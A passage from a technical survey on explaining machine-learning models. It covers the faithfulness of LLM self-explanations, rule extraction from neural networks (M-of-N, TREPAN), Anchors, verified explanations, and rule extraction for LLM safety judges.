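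Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, also found positive results when they compared predictions with and without explanations. They used a single domain and counterfactual questions written by language models.

### Behaviour in ordinary conversations

Tables of patients are convenient to study because only a short list of features could have caused an answer. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) studies real conversations between users and language models, where nobody knows in advance what caused a response. One model finds an unexpected behaviour in another, edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways, and measures how often the behaviour still occurs.

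For example, Gemma 3 27B had to explain a script containing the function

```
function randomNum(max, min) {
  return Math.floor(Math.random() * max) + min;
}
```

The function's parameters are named min and max, but its results are not limited to that range. For randomNum(10, 2), the random part runs from 0 to 9, and adding 2 gives 2 to 11. Gemma described the range as 2 to 9, and made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 runs. When the investigating model renamed the parameters a and b, Gemma made the mistake in only one of 30. The experiment shows, without relying on Gemma's own account, that the parameter names had misled it.

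The researchers then gave a predictor a conversation and a proposed edit, and asked whether the edit would change the behaviour. Three tools that read a model's internal values did not improve the predictions, although all three had helped in earlier studies of models with implanted quirks. The tools' output usually described both the edited feature and the behaviour, but rarely identified one as the cause of the other.

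Training can improve how well models predict their own behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to answer whether a given edit would change their behaviour, using the measured outcomes as the right answers. The models improved on new kinds of prompts and on planted hints, which were not part of the training. Training them to write open-ended explanations had mixed results. The researchers also warn against judging a method by planted hints alone, citing one by Hase and Potts that gained 35 points on hints but only 2 on more general questions.

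### Asking for the smallest change

One can ask the model what would have to be different for its answer to change, instead of asking for a reason. For example, a doctor might ask at what blood pressure the model would no longer predict heart disease. The model's reply is a self-generated counterfactual, and anyone can check it by giving the same model the patient's data with the new blood pressure in a new conversation.

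Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) did this with seven models in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*. They reduced three datasets, on income, house prices and heart disease, to two to four features and ran each model on every possible combination of values. They therefore knew exactly where each model's answer changed, and could check whether each reply was valid, meaning that the proposed change really does alter the model's answer, and minimal, meaning that no smaller change would have been enough.

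Suppose a model predicts heart disease for a man with a blood pressure of 135 and would stop doing so at 128. A doctor asks the model how low the man's blood pressure would have to be to change its prediction. A pressure of 110 would change it, but that is 18 points lower than necessary. An answer of 132 is closer to the man's actual pressure but wrong, because the model would still predict heart disease. The doctor learns the limit only if the model answers 128.

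When the researchers asked only for a change that would alter the answer, the replies were nearly always valid but made much larger changes than necessary. On the income data, 97% were valid on average. OpenAI's o3 gave valid replies every time on all three datasets, but its changes were larger than necessary by an average of 16% of the data's full range on income, 42% on house prices and 50% on heart disease. When asked what would make a cheaper house worth more than $1.5 million, o3 gave the largest house in the data, with the most bedrooms, bathrooms and floors, 46% of the time, which is correct but tells the user almost nothing.

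When the researchers asked for the smallest change, the average share of valid replies on income fell to 36%, and the models now usually changed too little. Only 15% of replies with this instruction, across all models and datasets, hit the exact minimum. For Llama 3.3 70B, 91% of the invalid replies on income remained invalid across 50 rewordings of the prediction task, so random variation did not cause the failures.

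Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, found more encouraging results with text. Ten models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families first classified film reviews or judged pairs of sentences from the e-SNLI collection, then edited the text so that their own answer would change. Each doubling of a model's size raised the share of successful edits by about 12 percentage points, whereas the 2025 study found no clear relationship between a model's general ability and its success. The tasks may explain the difference, since replacing "terrible" with "great" easily reverses a film review's rating, while finding a numerical threshold requires much more precise information about the model.

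In one version of the experiment, the model had to name the words that had decided its answer before editing them. The edits became smaller and overlapped more with the words that people had marked as evidence, but they changed the model's answer less often. The extra step made the explanations more plausible but less faithful, so scoring them only against human markings would have favored adding it.

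### Do the tests suit self-explanations?

*From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato et al., 2026) argues that the usual tests of faithfulness don't work for self-explanations. Most of these tests change the input and check whether the output changes. This relies partly on Jacovi and Goldberg's model assumption, that the same predictions come from the same reasoning. But a language model can give different answers and explanations to the same prompt.

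Another assumption is that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if its reasoning is similar. But a missing comma or a change in spacing can affect a language model's output, and asking for an explanation can change its answer. An edit to the input may therefore change the output because of how the edit is worded, not because the edited feature is important.

Tests that delete words also assume that each part of the input contributes independently. A language model may still predict a review's sentiment after every emotional word is deleted, because it can draw on general knowledge or guess. Deleting words can also produce text so unnatural that the model refuses to answer. Rewriting the text with another language model avoids this, but may leave patterns that the tested model can detect.

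These objections are convincing against tests that delete words and run the model once, but less so against better-designed experiments. Karvonen and colleagues run each version of a prompt 30 times, which deals with random variation. Mayne and colleagues use real records and allow two features to change together, so they don't need to assume independence. Herrewijnen and colleagues themselves note that if an explanation attributes an answer to certain words, and the answer stays the same when they are removed, that is evidence against the explanation. They mention simulatability only in a footnote because they consider it rooted in faithfulness and plausibility.

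They also propose judging self-explanations by actionability, meaning whether the explanations help people make better-informed decisions and act on them. For example, a model could present the clinical evidence for and against several diagnoses and leave the decision to the doctor, who would treat the text as an argument to examine, not a record of the model's reasoning. Several models could argue different positions. A model could also translate a technical explanation, such as a list of attributions, into plain language, with a separate check for invented or missing causes. They suggest testing actionability with experiments that compare people's accuracy, speed and workload with and without the explanations.

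This would measure something that NSG doesn't, since a predictor can benefit from an explanation that a doctor finds useless. But it can't replace tests of faithfulness. Herrewijnen and colleagues hold that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, and they cite studies in which people found self-explanations persuasive even when the model's answer was wrong. An argument for a diagnosis can be useful whatever produced it, because the doctor can check it against the patient. But a developer who wants to correct a model, or an applicant who wants to contest its decision, needs to know what the model relied on.

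## Rules from a network that recognises DNA promoters

A language model's written explanation covers one answer at a time. In the 1990s, researchers tried to explain the overall behaviour of much smaller networks with short sets of rules. In *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, Towell and Shavlik (1993) extracted such a set from a network that recognises promoters, the places in DNA where a cell starts copying a gene. The rules agreed with the network on 99% of its training examples, but only 10% of the time on the few that the network got wrong.

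### A network that starts from biologists' rules

DNA is a chain of four kinds of chemical unit, written A, C, G and T. Before a cell can copy a gene, a protein called RNA polymerase has to bind to the chain just ahead of it, mainly at two places about 10 and 35 positions before the point where copying starts. Each example in the study was a string of 57 letters, 50 before the starting point and 7 after it. Half of the 106 examples were known promoters, and half were random pieces of a virus's DNA that the protein does not bind to. The network has 228 inputs, one for each possible letter at each position.

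Towell and Shavlik built their starting network from 14 rules in the biological literature instead of using random weights. Under these rules, a sequence is a promoter if it has the right contact sites and the right conformation, meaning the twist that lines the sites up. Contact requires a "minus 35" site and a "minus 10" site, and one way to have a minus 10 site is to have the letters TATAAT starting at position −14. Rules like this require an exact match, but no position has the same letter in every promoter, so the rules rejected all 106 examples.

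A program called KBANN turned the rules into a network, with a unit for each concept. It gave large weights to the links that came from the rules and added other links with small weights, so that the network could learn to use evidence the biologists had left out. Ordinary training on the examples then adjusted all the weights.

### From weights to "at least M of N"

Each unit in this network computes

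a = 1 / (1 + exp(−s(Σ_j w_j a_j − θ)))

where w_j is the weight on input j, a_j is that input's value, θ is the threshold and s sets how steep the curve is. The output is close to 1 if the weighted sum is well above the threshold and close to 0 if it is well below. The extraction method assumes that every unit is either on or off in this way. It also assumes that training has not changed what a unit stands for, so that the unit built for "minus 10" can keep its name.

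Suppose a unit has seven inputs, A to G, with invented weights of 4.1, 4.0, 4.0, 3.9, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2 and a threshold of 10. The M-of-N method has six steps.

1. Group similar weights. The program keeps merging the two closest groups until none are within 0.25 of each other. Here it ends with A, B, C and D in one group and E, F and G in the other.
2. Replace each weight with its group's average, which gives 4 for the first group and 0.3 for the second.
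3. Drop groups that cannot matter. E, F and G add at most 0.9. Two of the large inputs make 8, which stays below 10 even with that 0.9, and three make 12 without it, so the small group never decides anything. A second check runs the training examples and drops any group whose removal never switches the unit on or off.
4. Refit the thresholds. Training continues with the weights fixed and a steeper curve, so that units behave more like switches. Suppose the threshold here stays at 10.
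5. Write down the rule: the unit is on if 4 × (the number of A, B, C and D that are true) is greater than 10.
6. Simplify it, which gives "at least 3 of these 4".

If two groups remain, the last step may produce several rules. In one of the paper's examples, a unit is on if 5.1 × (number true among B, C, D, E) + 3.5 × (number true among X, Y, Z) exceeds 10. That becomes three rules, which turn the unit on if at least two of the first group are true, if at least one of the first and two of the second are true, or if all of the second are true. If a unit would need more than five such rules, the program leaves it in its weighted form.

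The averaging step can introduce errors. If four weights are 3.3, 3.4, 3.5 and 3.6 and the threshold is 10.25, the three smallest add up to 10.2 and leave the unit off, while any other three turn it on. After averaging, every set of three adds up to 10.35 and turns the unit on. Changing the threshold can't fix this, because the rule now treats the four inputs alike. The second check in step 3 can also drop a group that would matter for a sequence outside the training examples.

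The older approach, which Towell and Shavlik call SUBSET, searches for every combination of inputs that is enough to turn a unit on. For the unit above, it would list four rules (A, B and C; A, B and D; and so on). The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of links, so a practical version has to stop the search early.

### What the extracted rules contained

Towell and Shavlik repeatedly trained on nine-tenths of the examples and tested on the rest. The biologists' rules had been right on 50% of the examples. On new sequences, the M-of-N rules were significantly more accurate than the rules from SUBSET and from three programs that learn or revise rules without a neural network. The M-of-N rules and the network did not differ significantly in accuracy. On a second task, finding the boundaries where cells cut unneeded sections out of copied genes, the M-of-N rules, the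 networks and two of the rule learners did not differ significantly, and SUBSET was much worse.

For promoters, SUBSET produced an average of 322 rules with 1,582 conditions. The M-of-N set printed in the paper has nine rules, extracted from a network of about 3,000 links.

None of the nine rules mentions conformation. The network had learned to ignore that part of the biologists' theory, and one of the other programs dropped it too, which suggests that the omission came from the data rather than the extraction. The rules also allow imperfect matches, which fits the biology because a promoter can work if enough bonds form between the protein and the DNA.

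The rules still take effort to read. One minus 10 rule requires at least two of C at position −12, A at −11 and T at −7. It also excludes A or G at −12, anything but A at −11, and C or G at −7. Together, these conditions require A at −11, and the letters at −12 and −7 must be C and A, C and T, or T and T, respectively. Other rules keep their weights and thresholds. Towell and Shavlik call the set "somewhat murky", though far clearer than the network.

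The fidelity figures depend heavily on whether the network was right.

| Rules extracted by | Task | Overall agreement | Agreement where the network is right | Agreement where it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-of-N | Promoters | 99% | 98% | 10% |
| SUBSET | Promoters | 87% | 90% | 24% |
| M-of-N | Gene boundaries | 93% | 95% | 31% |
| SUBSET | Gene boundaries | 86% | 87% | 38% |

The first row can't be exactly right, since 98% and 10% do not average to 99%, but the pattern is the same in all four. These are also training examples, on which the network made few mistakes. A promoter decision has only two answers, so when the rules disagree with a mistaken network, the rules are right. Towell and Shavlik think extraction removes small weights that had fitted accidents of the training data. This makes the rules good classifiers, and probably a good account of the biology, but they usually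 don't reproduce the network's mistakes, so they are little help in explaining why it misjudged a particular sequence.

They also tested the method on artificial problems with a known correct rule, such as "exactly two of these six features". They gave the network a slightly wrong version of the rule, then trained it on examples. Whenever the extracted M-of-N rules classified every possible case of the two-of-six problem correctly, they were the true rule. In all but one of the comparisons across two problems, the rules needed fewer examples than the network to become perfect, so they could be correct while the network was still making errors.

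In an earlier paper, *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks*, Towell and Shavlik limited the method to networks initialised from rules, because networks with random starting weights violate its assumptions.

### A decision tree grown from queries

In 1996 Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* removed this restriction with TREPAN, a program that does not use the network's weights. It builds a decision tree, in which each internal node tests the input and each leaf gives an answer. It replaces the correct answers in the training data with the network's answers, then grows a tree that predicts those.

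Ordinary tree-growing programs run short of data because every question divides the examples, leaving only a few for the lower nodes. TREPAN can generate more examples by drawing a random value for each feature, based on how often that value occurs in the training data. It keeps only the inputs that would reach the node, then uses the network to classify them. With the settings in the paper, it considers at least 1,000 inputs before choosing each question.

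TREPAN chooses a question by first finding the single condition that best separates the network's answers, for example "is there a T at −7?". It then tries to improve the question by adding conditions one at a time, with or without raising the number that must hold. "At least 1 of {a, b}" might become "at least 1 of {a, b, c}" or "at least 2 of {a, b, c}". The questions therefore have the same M-of-N form as Towell and Shavlik's rules.

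The program next expands the node with the highest value of

reach(n) × (1 − fidelity(n))

where reach is the share of inputs that arrive at node n, and fidelity covers only those inputs. A node that receives 40% of inputs and agrees on 90% of them scores 0.04, and comes before one that receives 10% and agrees on 70%, which scores 0.03. A node becomes a leaf when further queries show, with 95% confidence, that at least 95% of its inputs get the same answer from the network. The whole tree also stops at 15 questions.

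Craven and Shavlik tested TREPAN on networks for four tasks. The promoter data were a larger and harder set of 468 sequences. All figures are for examples outside the training data, and the last column can be calculated from the other three because each task has two possible answers.

| Task | Network's accuracy | Tree's accuracy | Fidelity | Network's errors that the tree repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
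| Heart disease | 84.5% | 81.8% | 94.1% | about 90% |
| Promoters | 90.6% | 87.6% | 85.7% | about 40% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 91.4% | 92.4% | about 58% |
| Votes in Congress | 92.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% | about 83% |

The trees had 9 to 12 questions on average. They were more accurate than trees that C4.5, a standard program, grew directly from the data, although the difference on promoters was not significant. For protein-coding DNA, C4.5 used 155 questions and reached 90.3% accuracy.

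The promoter tree had the lowest fidelity. It agreed with the true labels slightly more often (87.6%) than with the network it was supposed to explain (85.7%). The heart disease tree is a much better guide to its network, since it also repeats most of the network's errors. The 85.7% is not directly comparable with Towell and Shavlik's 99%, which was measured on training examples, with a smaller dataset and a different kind of network.

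### Reading the weights or only querying

M-of-N and TREPAN belong to the two main branches of a classification of rule-extraction methods that Andrews and colleagues proposed in 1995. *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks* (El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado, 2023) describes the classification in a review of 89 papers. Decompositional methods such as M-of-N use the weights to extract rules for each unit, then combine those rules. Pedagogical methods such as TREPAN use only the network's outputs for chosen inputs. A third group, called eclectic, examines the units but produces rules that go directly from inputs to outputs.

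A white-box method, which reads the network's weights, can show intermediate steps, such as whether a sequence has a minus 35 site. But it needs units that behave like switches, and small errors in each unit's rule can add up. TREPAN is a black-box method that works on any classifier that can be queried, including ones that are not neural networks. Its tree describes the network's answers, but not the steps that produce them.

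The results of querying also depend on which inputs the program generates. TREPAN draws each feature separately, so many of its sequences, like some of the imaginary loan applicants, may break patterns found in real data. A tree may therefore use several of its 15 questions to describe how the network classifies sequences that no organism has.

Both branches developed around small networks, and according to El Mekkaoui and colleagues, most methods still suit networks with few layers. The promoter network also receives all 57 letters at once, whereas automata are better suited to networks that read one symbol at a time.

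### Fidelity against size

A longer list of rules can follow a network more closely but is harder to understand. Towell and Shavlik point out that unless the extracted rules copy a unit and all its links, nothing limits how they may differ from the network. SUBSET could in principle reproduce a network completely, but only with far more rules than anyone could read. Even an early method that allowed at most four conditions per rule extracted more than 400 rules for one of a network's 23 outputs.

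M-of-N rules ease this conflict because one rule can replace many. "At least 10 of these 20 letters" is a single rule, but listing every combination of ten letters would take 184,756 rules with ten conditions each. The short form only helps when the network treats the conditions as roughly interchangeable. Otherwise, the program has to keep several groups with different weights, or average the weights and accept the errors.

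Vilone and Longo (2021), in *A Quantitative Evaluation of Global, Rule-Based Explanations of Post-Hoc, Model Agnostic Methods*, compared TREPAN with four other extractors that use only queries. They ran all five on networks for 15 datasets and scored the rules on eight measures, including fidelity. A statistical test on the rankings did not find enough evidence that any method was better than the others. The methods may still differ in quality, and a user who cares only about fidelity could have reason to prefer one, so a claim that one extractor is best needs to specify the data and the measure.

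### Checking a rule against the network

Every fidelity figure above comes from a sample of inputs. There are 4^57 possible sequences of 57 letters, or about 2 × 10^34, so no program can try them all. Wurm (2025) proved in *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* that, for networks with ReLU units, deciding whether a rule holds for every input is co-NP-complete. This applies to both simple if-then rules and M-of-N rules. One counterexample is enough to show that a rule is false, and it is easy to check once found. But if P ≠ NP, as is widely conjectured, no method can confirm all true rules in a reasonable time as networks grow.

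The proof turns a known hard problem into a rule check. The hard problem gives a list of clauses, such as "x or y or not z", and asks whether any choice of true and false satisfies all of them. Wurm builds a network with one unit per clause, which outputs 1 if the clause is true and 0 if all three of its parts are false. For q clauses, the last unit computes

ReLU(c₁ + … + c_q − (q − 1))

With three clauses, the output is 3 − 2 = 1 if all are true and 0 if one is false. So the rule "for inputs between 0 and 1, the output is always below 1" holds only if no choice makes every clause true. A fast method for checking such rules would therefore also solve the original problem quickly.

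This is a worst-case result, so a particular small network may still be easy to check. Wurm writes that, as far as he knows, nobody had tried to verify extracted rules before, but Craven and Shavlik mention that in 1995 Thrun had described a way to check an M-of-N rule against a network. Most people who extract rules from larger networks estimate fidelity from samples, and a high score applies only to inputs like those sampled. Rules for a single decision only have to hold for inputs similar to one example.

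### Recent methods and the remaining gap

In *NeuroRule* (September 2026), Kodavanti, Shahrzad and Miikkulainen presented a method that evolves rules to imitate a trained network. It starts with 100 candidate rule sets and combines and randomly changes them over 200 generations, favouring those that agree with the network most often. A second version also favours sets with fewer conditions. They tested the method on small networks for breast cancer, heart disease and diabetes, trained on patients with typical values and tested on patients with both typical and extreme values.

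Favouring short rules cut the average number of conditions from 38.6 to 1.5 for breast cancer, from 132.4 to 7.0 for heart disease and from 102.9 to 5.8 for diabetes, when the typical 80% of patients made up the main dataset. Accuracy barely fell, and sometimes improved.

The study's three measures are accuracy on typical patients, accuracy on extreme patients and the number of conditions. Fidelity guided the evolution but is not one of them. The breast cancer figures give some idea of it. On typical patients the network was always right and the short rules were right 94.7% of the time, so the two agreed on 94.7% of those patients. On extreme patients the network was right 75.9% of the time and the rules 92.5%, so they must have disagreed on at least 16.6% of those patients.

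Kodavanti and colleagues see the higher accuracy as a sign that the rules capture general principles, and they may be right. A hospital looking for a simple diagnostic rule would be pleased with the result. But a hospital that already used the network and wanted to know how it classifies unusual patients would get a misleading picture, much as with the promoter rules.

They also evolved rules without the original data, by giving the network random inputs within each feature's range. The rules' accuracy on typical heart patients fell from 90.0% to 83.5%. The researchers attribute the drop to the rules copying the network's poor answers in regions where it had little training data. If so, the less accurate rules may describe the network better across its whole range of inputs.

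Leandro (2026) argues in *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended* that approximating a trained network with rules always leaves an "irreducible fidelity gap". He instead pushes the weights to −1, 0 or 1 during training, in a network whose units limit their output to between 0 and 1. Some units then compute a logical operation exactly. For example, max(0, x + y − 1) is a form of "x and y", because with inputs of 0 or 1 it gives 1 only if both are 1. If every unit computes a logical operation exactly, a logical formula can represent the whole network without approximation.

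So far this has reduced accuracy. On one artificial problem, the best run produced an exact formula that was right on 97.2% of the test cases, but the average over ten runs was 71.4%. No other problem produced an exact formula. On heart disease, three versions of the training averaged 57% to 61%, no better than calling every patient in the test set healthy.

"Irreducible" is too strong for networks with a finite number of possible inputs. The three-condition rule for the invented spam filter matched the filter exactly, and a complete list of rules exists in principle even for the promoter network. The gap between the rules and the network comes from keeping the list short enough to read.

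## Rules for single decisions, and for a language model that judges text

A rule for a single decision is easier to find than rules for a whole network, such as the promoter rules, which left out most of their network's mistakes. In *Anchors*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) proposed a way to find single-decision rules with black-box access, two years after they introduced LIME. An anchor is a condition that the input meets and that, while it holds, makes changes to the rest of the input almost never change the output.

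In one example, a recurrent network rates "This movie is not bad" as positive, and LIME gives "not" a positive score. A reader who applies that score to a sentence containing "not good" will expect "not" to favor a positive rating, but there it counts against one. The anchor is IF the sentence contains "not" AND "bad", THEN positive. It applies only to sentences that contain both words.

### Precision and coverage

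To test a rule, the method generates variants of the input x and queries the network on each one. Among the variants that satisfy the rule, precision is the share for which the network gives the same output as for x. Coverage is the share of all variants that satisfy the rule.

prec(A) = average over z from D(z|A) of 1[f(z) = f(x)]

cov(A) = average over z from D(z) of A(z)

D(z) is the distribution the method draws variants from, and D(z|A) is the same distribution limited to variants that satisfy rule A. 1[f(z) = f(x)] is 1 if the outputs match and 0 otherwise, and A(z) is 1 if z satisfies the rule.

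Suppose the method draws 1,000 variants, the rule holds in 200 of them, and the output stays the same in 194 of those. The precision is 194/200 = 0.97 and the coverage is 200/1,000 = 0.20. The precision doesn't measure how often the output changes in the other 800 variants.

Ribeiro and colleagues require a precision of at least 0.95, with 95% confidence. These 200 variants are not enough to establish that, because a rule with a true precision of exactly 0.95 would do at least this well about one time in eight. The method would therefore draw more variants before accepting the rule.

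The search builds rules from the bottom up:

1. Start with the empty rule, which holds for every variant.
2. Extend each current rule by one more condition that the input meets, in every possible way.
3. Estimate the precision of the extended rules and keep the best ten. To save queries, the program draws new variants mainly for rules that are hard to rank.
4. Record a rule as an anchor if its precision exceeds 0.95 even at the low end of its confidence range.
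5. Repeat, discarding rules with less coverage than the best anchor so far, and output the anchor with the most coverage.

The search always ends, because a rule that lists every feature of the input is an anchor, though a nearly useless one. Its running time depends on how long each query takes. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2025), in *MAnchors*, measured an average of 0.23 seconds per explanation for a small network on income data, but 513 seconds for Llama 3 8B, a language model that rated film reviews. Reusing unfinished rules from similar reviews cut this to 59 seconds. The original method's anchors for Llama had an average coverage of only 0.10, so the average anchor applied to a tenth of the variants of one review, not of all reviews.

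### Predicting the model with an anchor

Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether anchors help people predict a model's output. The 26 participants, all students who had taken or were taking a machine learning course, predicted the output of models for income and re-arrest, and of a network that answers questions about a picture. They could also choose "I don't know". The table shows how often their predictions were right and, in brackets, the share of cases in which they made a prediction.

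| Participants saw | Income | Re-arrest | Picture 1 | Picture 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 54.8% (79.6%) | 83.1% (63.5%) | 61.5% (39.8%) | 68.4% (30.8%) |
| One LIME explanation | 68.3% (89.2%) | 98.1% (55.4%) | 57.5% (71.5%) | 76.3% (54.2%) |
| One anchor | 100.0% (43.1%) | 97.8% (24.6%) | 93.0% (31.9%) | 98.9% (27.3%) |

Anchors made people more careful and more accurate. On income, participants with a LIME explanation were right in about 61% of all cases and wrong in about 28%, while those with an anchor were right in 43% and never wrong. Anchor users were also faster, taking 13.0 seconds per prediction compared with 28.5. After a second explanation, LIME users were slightly ahead on income (89.9% to 87.4%), but on re-arrest they fell to 72.9% while anchor users stayed at 95.8%. Of the 26 participants, 21 preferred anchors.

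An anchor can also expose unexpected behaviour. When a question-answering network was shown a photograph of a dog, the anchor for its answer "dog" was the single word "What". The network gave that answer to both "What animal is featured in this picture?" and "What toenail is paired in this flowchart?"

### The variants decide what the guarantee covers

The 0.95 precision applies only to variants like those the program generates. Suppose the program tests the rule IF the message contains "prize", THEN reject on the invented spam filter, and draws variants from a mailbox in which 97 of every 100 messages with "prize" come from strangers and contain a link. The filter rejects those 97, so the rule is an anchor. If the program instead decides by coin flips whether there is a link and whether the sender is in the address book, the same filter rejects only one in four messages with "prize", and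 the rule's precision drops to 0.25.

For text, Ribeiro and colleagues describe replacing words with similar words of the same part of speech. According to *Understanding Post-hoc Explainers* (2023), the default code instead replaces words with a placeholder for unknown words, and it looks for the shortest rule rather than the one with the most coverage. *A Sea of Words* (2022) found that the default code put the word "indie" in four anchors for a model that does not depend on that word.

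For images, the original method keeps some patches and pastes another picture over the rest. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that the images the network receives, such as a beagle's face under water, are unrealistic, and that anchors for different images are not comparable. *GANchors* (2019) proposes using image-generating networks to produce more natural variants.

With tables of data, the choice of variants matters too. *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* (2022) notes that the Anchors code can generate rows that do not come from the input distribution. *Provably Precise, Succinct and Efficient Explanations for Decision Trees* (2022) ran Anchors once on training data and once on uniformly random rows. It reports that the rules were neither precise nor short in either setting, while its own method exceeded 98% precision. Decision trees are a convenient test because a program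 can calculate a rule's true precision.

### Proving that the rule holds

Logic-based methods look for a set of feature values that guarantees the output whatever values the other features take, and they do this without sampling. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) calls such a set a sufficient explanation, and calls it minimal if dropping any single feature would break the guarantee. All the features together are always sufficient, so the usual procedure starts with the full set and tries to drop features one at a time.

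Suppose a friend sends a message containing the word "prize" and a link, and the spam filter accepts it. If "prize" may vary while the other two inputs stay fixed, the filter still accepts, so the program drops "prize". If the link may vary too, h is at most 2 + 2 − 3 − 1 = 0, so the filter still accepts and the program drops the link. If the sender may also vary, the filter rejects a stranger's message with "prize" and a link, so the program keeps the sender. The explanation is that the filter accepts every message from a sender in the address book.

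The result can depend on the order in which the program tries to drop conditions. For example, a stranger's message with neither a prize nor a link passes the filter, and either absence alone guarantees this. If the program first tries to drop the condition that there is no prize, its explanation will be the missing link, and vice versa.

In *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations*, Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019) used proofs to check anchors. Their models were boosted trees rather than neural networks. A boosted tree model adds up the scores of many small decision trees. One model classified animals, and the anchor for a pit viper was IF no hair, no milk, no teeth and no fins, THEN reptile. A toad in the same dataset meets all four conditions, but the model classifies it as an amphibian. The proved rule for the viper has six conditions, including a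 tail and zero legs.

They found that 80.5% of anchors on income data failed somewhere in the space of possible inputs. The figure was above 99% on two other datasets but only 3.0% on loans. These figures make Anchors look worse than it is, because a single exception counts as a failure, even if that combination of values never occurs. Anchors promises only 95% precision, and only on the variants it generates. The toad is stronger evidence against Anchors because it is a real row in the data.

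For boosted trees, the proofs took about as long as LIME and Anchors. *FAME* (2026) explains that neural networks are much harder because the program has to run a verifier repeatedly as it tries to drop features. A verifier is software that either proves that the output cannot change or finds a counterexample. In the worst case, the time for each run grows exponentially with the size of the network. Replacing the network with a simpler surrogate is faster, but then the proof may not hold for the network itself.

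In practice, the verifier has a time limit. If it runs out of time on a pixel, the usual procedure keeps that pixel in the explanation, though it may be irrelevant. In *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2025) show that for a handwritten digit and a network with about 230,000 ReLU units, the resulting explanation covered too much of the picture to be useful.

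Their method separates the pixels that provably matter, where the verifier found a change that alters the answer, from those the verifier could not settle. The first group was small and pointed to a recognisable change of the digit. The researchers report meaningful explanations for networks with hundreds of thousands of ReLU units, whereas explanations proved to be minimal are hard to compute beyond very small networks. But the proofs cover only changes up to a set size in each pixel. The choice is therefore between a rule that is probably right on one program's variants and needs only queries, and a proof that needs the weights and far more computing time.

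### Reasons for and against a verdict

Companies increasingly use language models to judge text, for example to decide whether a request to a chatbot is harmful. Users of such a judge want to know its general policy, and a rule for one request cannot show that. *Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations* (Gajcin, Miehling and colleagues, 2025) presents GloVE, a method that merges local explanations, which cover single decisions, into a global one. GloVE is unrelated to the older GloVe word embeddings.

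The local step, called CLoVE, produces reasons for and against a decision. In one example, a judge wrongly labelled the question "How do I cut off the heads of some fish I am cooking?" as harmful.

1. A second language model, the generator, proposes short concepts that support each possible verdict.
2. LIME finds the words that pushed the judge towards each verdict, here "cut off" for harmful and "fish" and "cooking" for harmless.
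3. A language model acting as verifier discards every concept that these words do not support.

The result is: harmful BECAUSE cutting off heads, distressing imagery DESPITE culinary context, genuine inquiry.

GloVE then puts the concepts from all the local explanations into a graph, with one group of nodes for "harmful" and one for "harmless". Arrows connect the concepts that supported a verdict with those that opposed it in the same explanation. GloVE repeatedly picks a cluster of similar concepts and has a language model suggest common labels. Another program, FactReasoner, estimates how likely each concept is to imply each label. The label that the most concepts imply replaces those concepts and takes over their arrows.

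Suppose, as an invented example, that one explanation is harmful BECAUSE weapon making DESPITE game setting, and another is harmful BECAUSE cutting off heads DESPITE culinary context. If "violence" replaces the first concept of each, the final rule is

harmful IF violence DESPITE game setting, culinary context

The rule applies to any text that contains violence and at least one of the other two concepts. Merging therefore extended the rule to weapon making in a recipe, which no local explanation covered. Gajcin and colleagues prove a lower bound on how well the merged concepts follow from the original ones, but the bound shrinks with every round of merging.

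### How closely the rules match the judges

Gajcin and colleagues extracted rules for two judges that detect harmful content, Granite Guardian and LlamaGuard. They compared GloVE with GELPE, an earlier method that fits a decision tree to important words. The table shows fidelity on seven datasets.

| Dataset | Granite Guardian: GloVE | Granite Guardian: GELPE | LlamaGuard: GloVE | LlamaGuard: GELPE |
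|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentHarm | 0.88 | 0.61 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| BeaverTails | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| HarmBench | 0.98 | 0.34 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| OpenAIMod | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.68 |
| SafeRLHF | 0.84 | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.61 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 0.95 | 0.22 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| XSTest | 0.74 | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.63 |

GloVE matched or beat GELPE on every dataset for Granite Guardian, but on only two of the seven for LlamaGuard. The highest scores, on HarmBench and SimpleSafetyTests, are the least informative. Both datasets consist of harmful requests, so a good judge answers "harmful" almost every time, and a rule that always gave that answer would score nearly as well. On OpenAIMod and XSTest, which contains harmless requests that sound dangerous, GloVE's fidelity to LlamaGuard is not far above the 0.5 expected from coin flips.

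GELPE's lead in those two cases is also misleading. Its F1 score for agreement with LlamaGuard was 0.08 on XSTest and 0.28 on OpenAIMod, compared with 0.66 and 0.67 for GloVE. Its rules therefore probably missed most of one kind of verdict. Small gaps in fidelity are weak evidence, because GloVE's own fidelity differs by up to 0.09 between two sets of results in the paper.

Gajcin and colleagues also paraphrased the texts or pasted unrelated content around them, and they count the rules' stable accuracy as a strength of GloVE. On OpenAIMod, unrelated content lowered Granite Guardian's accuracy by 0.29, while the accuracy of the rules rose by 0.04. Because the rules and Granite Guardian had been almost equally accurate before, they must now have disagreed on roughly 30% of the texts or more. Stable accuracy would be good in a classifier, but these rules no longer described the judge well.

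In a user study, 18 employees predicted the judge's verdict on ten XSTest requests. Those given GloVE's rules were right 60% of the time and those given GELPE's 58%, which is not a significant difference. Every participant saw rules, so the study cannot show whether either set helped. Gajcin and colleagues report that participants struggled to understand the rules.

### From proofs about single nodes to one rule set

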